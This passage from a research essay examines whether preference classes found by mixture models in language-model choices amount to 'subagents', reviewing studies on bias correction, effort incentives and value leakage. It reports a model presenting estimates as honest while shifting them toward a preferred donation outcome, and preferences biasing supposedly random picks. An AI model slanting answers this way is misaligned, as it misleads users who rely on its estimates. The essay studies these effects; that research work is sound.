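The researcher collects the data again with ten wordings, both orders and newly assigned letters on every call. Four answers in each condition give 80 answers for each of the 780 pairs. The count from the pooled answers is again 1.84, so keeping the same letter for each project did not cause the earlier result. The model sticks to one position in 6% of pairs, and its refusals are rare and unrelated to the projects.

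The researcher then fits the enlarged one-ranking model and simulates 99 data sets from it. The mixture's count is typically 1.4 on these data sets and reaches 1.84 in two of them, which gives a p-value of 0.03. The biases would therefore produce some of the second class without a second ordering, but probably not all of it. Adding the same bias terms to both classes of the mixture reduces the weight of the class that favours parks from 30% to 15%.

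On held-out pairs, the squared error is 0.0105 for the plain Bradley-Terry model, 0.0045 for the enlarged one-ranking model and 0.0037 for the mixture with bias terms. About 0.0025 of each error is unavoidable, so the bias terms remove three quarters of the avoidable error and the second class removes another tenth. This second improvement is small, but it also appears on held-out wordings and orders. If the mixture had predicted no better than the enlarged model, the researcher would have had no reason to keep the second class.

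The class also passes the stability checks. Its share stays between 12% and 18% under every wording. On pairs where the classes strongly disagree, the park wins 17% of the time when it comes first and 13% when it comes second. As a negative control, the researcher asks which project would cost more to build, and fitting the same mixture yields one class.

The researcher now has good evidence that about 15% of the answers depart from the main ranking to favour parks, and that the layout did not cause this. The pattern could come from a second ranking, or from a single ranking in which the value of green space varies smoothly from call to call, raising or lowering all the parks together.

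### When a correction removes a real preference

The researcher could add a term for shared variation in the value of parks, and the second class might then disappear. Suppose clinics lead parks by 2 on average, and the value of all parks varies by a common amount with a standard deviation of 1.9. With no other noise, a park beats a clinic about 15% of the time. A 15% minority that always prefers parks would produce the same rate.

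An analyst can distinguish a preference class from smooth variation by comparing pairs with different gaps. With smooth variation, a park would win 30% of the time against a clinic that leads it by 1, but only 2% of the time against a clinic that leads it by 4. With a minority that always prefers parks, a park would win about 15% of the time in both cases. If the win rate is nearly constant and the analyst includes only the smooth term, the correction will hide a real second ordering.

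Adding variance terms to the one-ranking model can also hide a real second class. If that class differs from the first only in where it places one project, the enlarged model can fit the disagreement as uncertainty about that project. Fitting the mixture to data simulated from this model will then produce a similar second class, so the null test may miss a real minority. Allowing every wording its own utilities would likewise hide any preference that depends on context.

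Xu and colleagues measured the harm that over-correction can do by trying to recover the five best of 30 answers from a judge's comparisons. For a simulated judge with no bias, correcting for elaboration lowered the share recovered from 86% to 79%. For five real judges that were biased but competent, it raised the share by 20 to 32 percentage points. The correction relies on the assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration. As the correlation between the two rises, the benefit shrinks, and the correction becomes harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting.

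One safeguard is to try a correction on a few answers of known quality and use it only if it helps. Researchers can't do this for preferences, because nobody has a trusted list of what a language model prefers. If a model chooses longer jokes, length may be biasing its judgement, or the model may find longer jokes funnier. Showing the model a short and a long version of each joke would measure the effect of length, but the researcher would still have to decide whether to call that effect a bias.

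Adding classes instead of bias terms can introduce errors of its own. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) simulated questionnaires answered by two groups of people. Fitting a third class did little to help recover the real structure, and could make questions seem to work differently in different groups when they did not.

The researcher can estimate the risk of over-correction by planting a second preference ordering in simulated answers and running the whole procedure on them. Suppose the procedure detects a planted class in 90 of 100 trials when the class has 15% of the weight, but in only 20 of 100 when it has 5%. A negative result on the real data would then be good evidence against a 15% minority but weak evidence against a 5% one.

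## When would a remaining class count as a subagent?

A class that passes every control, like the one that favours parks in 15% of the answers about public projects, is still only a description of choice frequencies. The mixture model draws a class separately for each answer, so nothing in the description lasts from one answer to the next or has any effect after the questionnaire ends. Calling the class a subagent, with stable goals of its own, means making four further claims.

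| Claim | What the fitted class shows | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The same ordering holds across tasks | A ranking in one questionnaire | The class also predicts how the model divides a town's budget |
| The ordering influences other behaviour | How often each option wins | In some runs the model works harder on park proposals or slants its advice towards parks |
| The ordering has an internal basis | Nothing | A pattern of internal activity comes before the park answers, and removing it removes them |
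| The parts combine or compete | Shares that add up to one | A rule predicts what the model does when the orderings conflict |

The Vermont study can't support the claim about tasks, because Chawla and colleagues fitted each task separately and nothing links a component on jokes to one on moral dilemmas. Such links may be hard to find, since they counted about three components for Gemma 4 31B on jokes and one on the Moral Machine. If the three were subagents, they would all have to share one moral ranking. That is possible, since people with different senses of humour can agree about ethics, but it would make the subagents less like separate systems of value.

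### A parliament of thoughts

The case for a plural reading starts from how developers train language models. A model learns from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, then from the feedback of many annotators, who may apply different values to the same comparison. Chawla and colleagues argue that both stages embed "a population of perspectives" in the model. In their view, which they call the "parliament of thoughts", each answer comes from a weighted combination of perspectives, in a process closer to voting than to one person's deliberation. They suggest that alignment may therefore be "a question of governance".

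The argument gives a good reason to expect a mixture. A model that predicts text by an unknown author does best when the probability it gives each answer matches the share of authors who would write it, and those shares are a mixture of the authors' choice probabilities. But the model could learn the shares without learning the groups. If 65% of authors would choose A, it only needs to give A a probability of 0.65. Representing the groups might be an efficient way to get thousands of such probabilities right, so internal perspectives are plausible, but we can't infer them from the training data alone.

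The training argument also doesn't explain why the counts vary so much. All seven models learned from many authors, yet nine of the 28 fits have a count close to one. Factual questions, on which authors' values should matter little, need almost as many components as questions of judgement.

Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave "as if" they had several orderings, and they call for checks against the models' reasoning or internal activations. Their analysis used only the final letter of each reply, even when the model had reasoned first.

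### Structured inconsistency without subagents

A single chooser who compares items on several attributes can be systematically inconsistent. Chawla and colleagues cite a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky for this explanation. Suppose someone choosing between two flats takes the cheaper one, unless the rents differ by less than $150, in which case they take the larger one. Flat A costs $1,000 and has 40 square metres, B costs $1,100 and has 50, and C costs $1,200 and has 60. They choose B over A and C over B for size, but A over C for rent. These choices form a cycle even though one person followed the same rule throughout.

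No mixture of orderings can produce a cycle in which every choice is certain, so this chooser would violate the triangle inequality. Noise can hide the cycle, though. If the chooser follows the rule in a third of its answers and flips a coin in the rest, each winner in the cycle wins 67% of the time, and a mixture of three orderings in equal shares fits perfectly. Comparisons of this kind can easily arise in the Moral Machine because its characters differ in age, sex, profession and whether they obey the signal. In GPT-OSS 20B's cycle, the athlete and the executive are both men and differ in occupation, while the old woman differs from both in age and sex, so different attributes may have decided different pairs.

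Correlated noise can have a similar effect even if the model is equally uncertain about every item. Suppose a story has an average utility of 1 and two puns have averages of 0.5 and 0. Each utility varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, but the utilities of the two puns have a correlation of 0.98. The model then chooses the better pun over the worse one 99% of the time, because most of their variation cancels out. It chooses the story over the better pun 64% of the time and over the worse pun 76% of the time, but strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose the story over the worse pun at least 99% of the time. A mixture could describe these choices as coming from one outlook that loves puns and another that doesn't, even though the model's liking for puns varies smoothly around a single average.

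Chawla and colleagues attribute their results on the factual tasks to patchy knowledge. For half-lives, they suggest that models with partial knowledge become confused in several persistent ways, while models with almost none settle on one uninformative ranking. The same could happen with jokes. If a model notices a pun in some runs and misses it in others, the joke will rank high in one component and low in another, although the model's taste is the same in both.

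### Preferred outcomes that do not motivate

A subagent that wanted parks would presumably try to get them. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for outcomes that they prefer in forced choices. They used seven models and four writing tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. The two prompts were otherwise identical.

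Three language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs of entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided the winner. If preferences act as incentives, the entry written for the preferred outcome should win more than half the time.

The researchers ran three more comparisons with the same tasks to check that the models could vary their effort and that the judges could detect it. The table shows how often the first version named in each row won, excluding ties.

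| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The preferred outcome had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort had a clear effect in 25 of them. The plea also changed the text measurably. For example, it added an average of about 66 words to the incident reports, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

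Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. The win rate did not rise with the utility gap between the two outcomes. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference. The models were able to write better essays, since the plea for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, but their entries for preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt.

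This is strong evidence against a large effect, but the interval does not rule out a small one, so the conclusion that these preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives" is slightly too strong. The harmful outcomes also show that models don't always ignore the promised consequence. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed outright refusals, so the poorer entries may be a milder form of refusal. They did not test the latest frontier models.

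The study fitted one ranking per model and did not look for classes, but its results give reason to require strong evidence before counting a class as a subagent. The single rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices and still had no detectable effect on the writing. There is less reason to call a class a motive if it exists only in forced choices. Any effect it had on the writing would also be harder to detect. Suppose a class with 15% of the weight improved the writing as much as the plea for effort did, but only in its own 15% of runs. The win rate would rise from 50% to about 54%. With roughly 300 pairs per model and task, chance alone can move the rate by more than that.

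### Preferences that do affect behaviour

Other evidence shows that a model's preferences can influence what it does. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, to pick randomly between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it. Giving the model a clock, which it could have used to make a random choice, lowered the correlation only to 0.53. The model often decided how to use the time after seeing it, so it could still pick the activity it preferred. A coin-flipping tool lowered the correlation to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their maximum reasoning setting. The researchers could not rule out that the ratings partly reflect what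 a model thinks is good for the user.

Choosing between two activities is still close to answering a questionnaire. In a stronger test from the same study, models were asked to send a small sum in bitcoin with a tool that always failed. The number of attempts a model made before giving up correlated with how much it said it liked a donation to the recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were fewer than 20 recipients, so the lowest of these correlations could easily be due to chance.

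A model's values can also shift its estimates. Betley and colleagues asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the good cause required an answer below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly described its estimates as honest while lowering them from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million.

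These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Ackerman. Changing an estimate can directly cause the good donation, whereas better writing only raises the chance of winning a competition. The giraffe test also used a broad contrast between good and bad causes, while the writing study used each model's own ranking, including its preferences between nationalities and religions. A preference might therefore steer an answer that is open to judgement without making the model work harder. Betley and colleagues do not assume that a model pursues its values in every context.

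Evidence on whether preferences carry over between tasks is similarly mixed. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 different personas and estimated their preferences from 15 established tests and from three games about shared resources and risks. Estimates from the tests did not consistently predict choices in the games, but estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. A class found in a questionnaire may therefore not predict behaviour in other tasks, and researchers might do better to look for classes directly in the behaviour they want to explain.

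All these studies concern a model's overall preferences. To test a minority class, a researcher could copy a conversation after the model has done some general reasoning, then ask about parks and clinics in one copy and set a budgeting task in the other. If the reasoning that leads to park answers also leads to larger park budgets, the same ordering affects both tasks.

### Voices in the reasoning

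Some evidence suggests that different perspectives interact within a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary versions of the same models on 8,262 problems, using a language model to label the written reasoning. After adjusting for length, the share of texts that shifted between perspectives was 21 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 points higher for QwQ-32B than for their ordinary versions. In one rewriting task, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a phrase, objected that it added an idea missing from the original, and tried another.

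The researchers also strengthened an internal feature of a smaller model linked to expressions of surprise in conversation. This improved accuracy and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. A subagent claim needs this kind of internal evidence, and the result shows one way perspectives might interact. But the perspectives all served the same aim, a correct answer, and the study did not test whether any of them reappeared with the same preferences in other problems.

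Such debates can't explain all of the Vermont components. Kim and colleagues found little conversational reasoning in ordinary models of any size, including one from the Qwen 2.5 family. Yet Qwen 2.5 14B, which has no separate reasoning stage, has an effective count of 4.48 on half-lives.

The plural reading also fits poorly with the single internal direction that Gilg and colleagues used to steer Gemma 3 27B's choices in every role. The roles seem to share a mechanism for comparing options, whereas we might expect separate subagents to have their own.

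### What a theory of composite agents requires

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) defines an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An outcome's utility to the agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it, so the agent prefers outcomes it considers more likely. The paper examines when several agents can combine into a larger one that leaves each of them better off by its own utility function.

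There are two standard ways to combine them. With weights β that add up to one, the linear pool and the logarithmic pool are

P(o) = Σ βᵢ Pᵢ(o)

P(o) = (1/Z) × Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The linear pool is the mixture model. Lee and colleagues compare it to a random dictatorship, because one member, drawn by lot, decides each outcome. They prove that it can never make one member better off without making another worse off, and build their theory on the logarithmic pool.

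The logarithmic pool can benefit every agent if there are at least three outcomes. Suppose two equally weighted agents both give the first outcome 90%. One gives the other two outcomes 9% and 1%, and the other reverses those figures. Their logarithmic pool gives the first outcome 94% and each of the others 3%. The shared favourite gains probability because the agents disagree about the other two outcomes. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.36 to −0.32, whereas a linear pool would lower it to −0.45.

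Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, no pool of two different agents benefits both. If one agent chooses A 90% of the time and the other 70%, the equally weighted pool chooses it 82% of the time. The second agent gains, but the first loses. A forced choice between A and B records only two outcomes, so it can't reveal a combination that benefits every member.

The theory has the awkward consequence that a composite agent made of Bradley-Terry members with fixed weights would have an effective component count of one. In a choice between two options, a logarithmic pool averages the members' utility gaps. If one member has a gap of 4 in favour of A and another has a gap of 1 in favour of B, equal weights give a gap of 1.5 in favour of A, and A wins 82% of the time. Because an average of utilities is itself a utility, a single Bradley-Terry class fits the pool's choices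 perfectly, however many members it has. The classes in a mixture correspond instead to the linear pool, which the theory rules out as unstable.

Lee and colleagues prove that any set of probabilities, as long as none is zero, can be split into as many different subagents as you like, so the existence of a decomposition isn't evidence that a class is a subagent either. For example, a gap of 1 is the average of 3 and −1, but also of 101 and −99. They add that the components need not be interpretable or correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

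The paper contains proofs and no experiments, but its theorem about the "Waluigi effect" could be tested. This effect is the observation that training a model to be helpful can make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. According to the theorem, if a benevolent component gains weight while the model's overall probabilities barely change, either a component with opposing tendencies must also gain weight or other components that lean the same way as the benevolent one must lose some. To test this, researchers would have to identify the components before the training, for example from the model's internal activity. Otherwise they could choose a decomposition afterwards that confirms the theorem.
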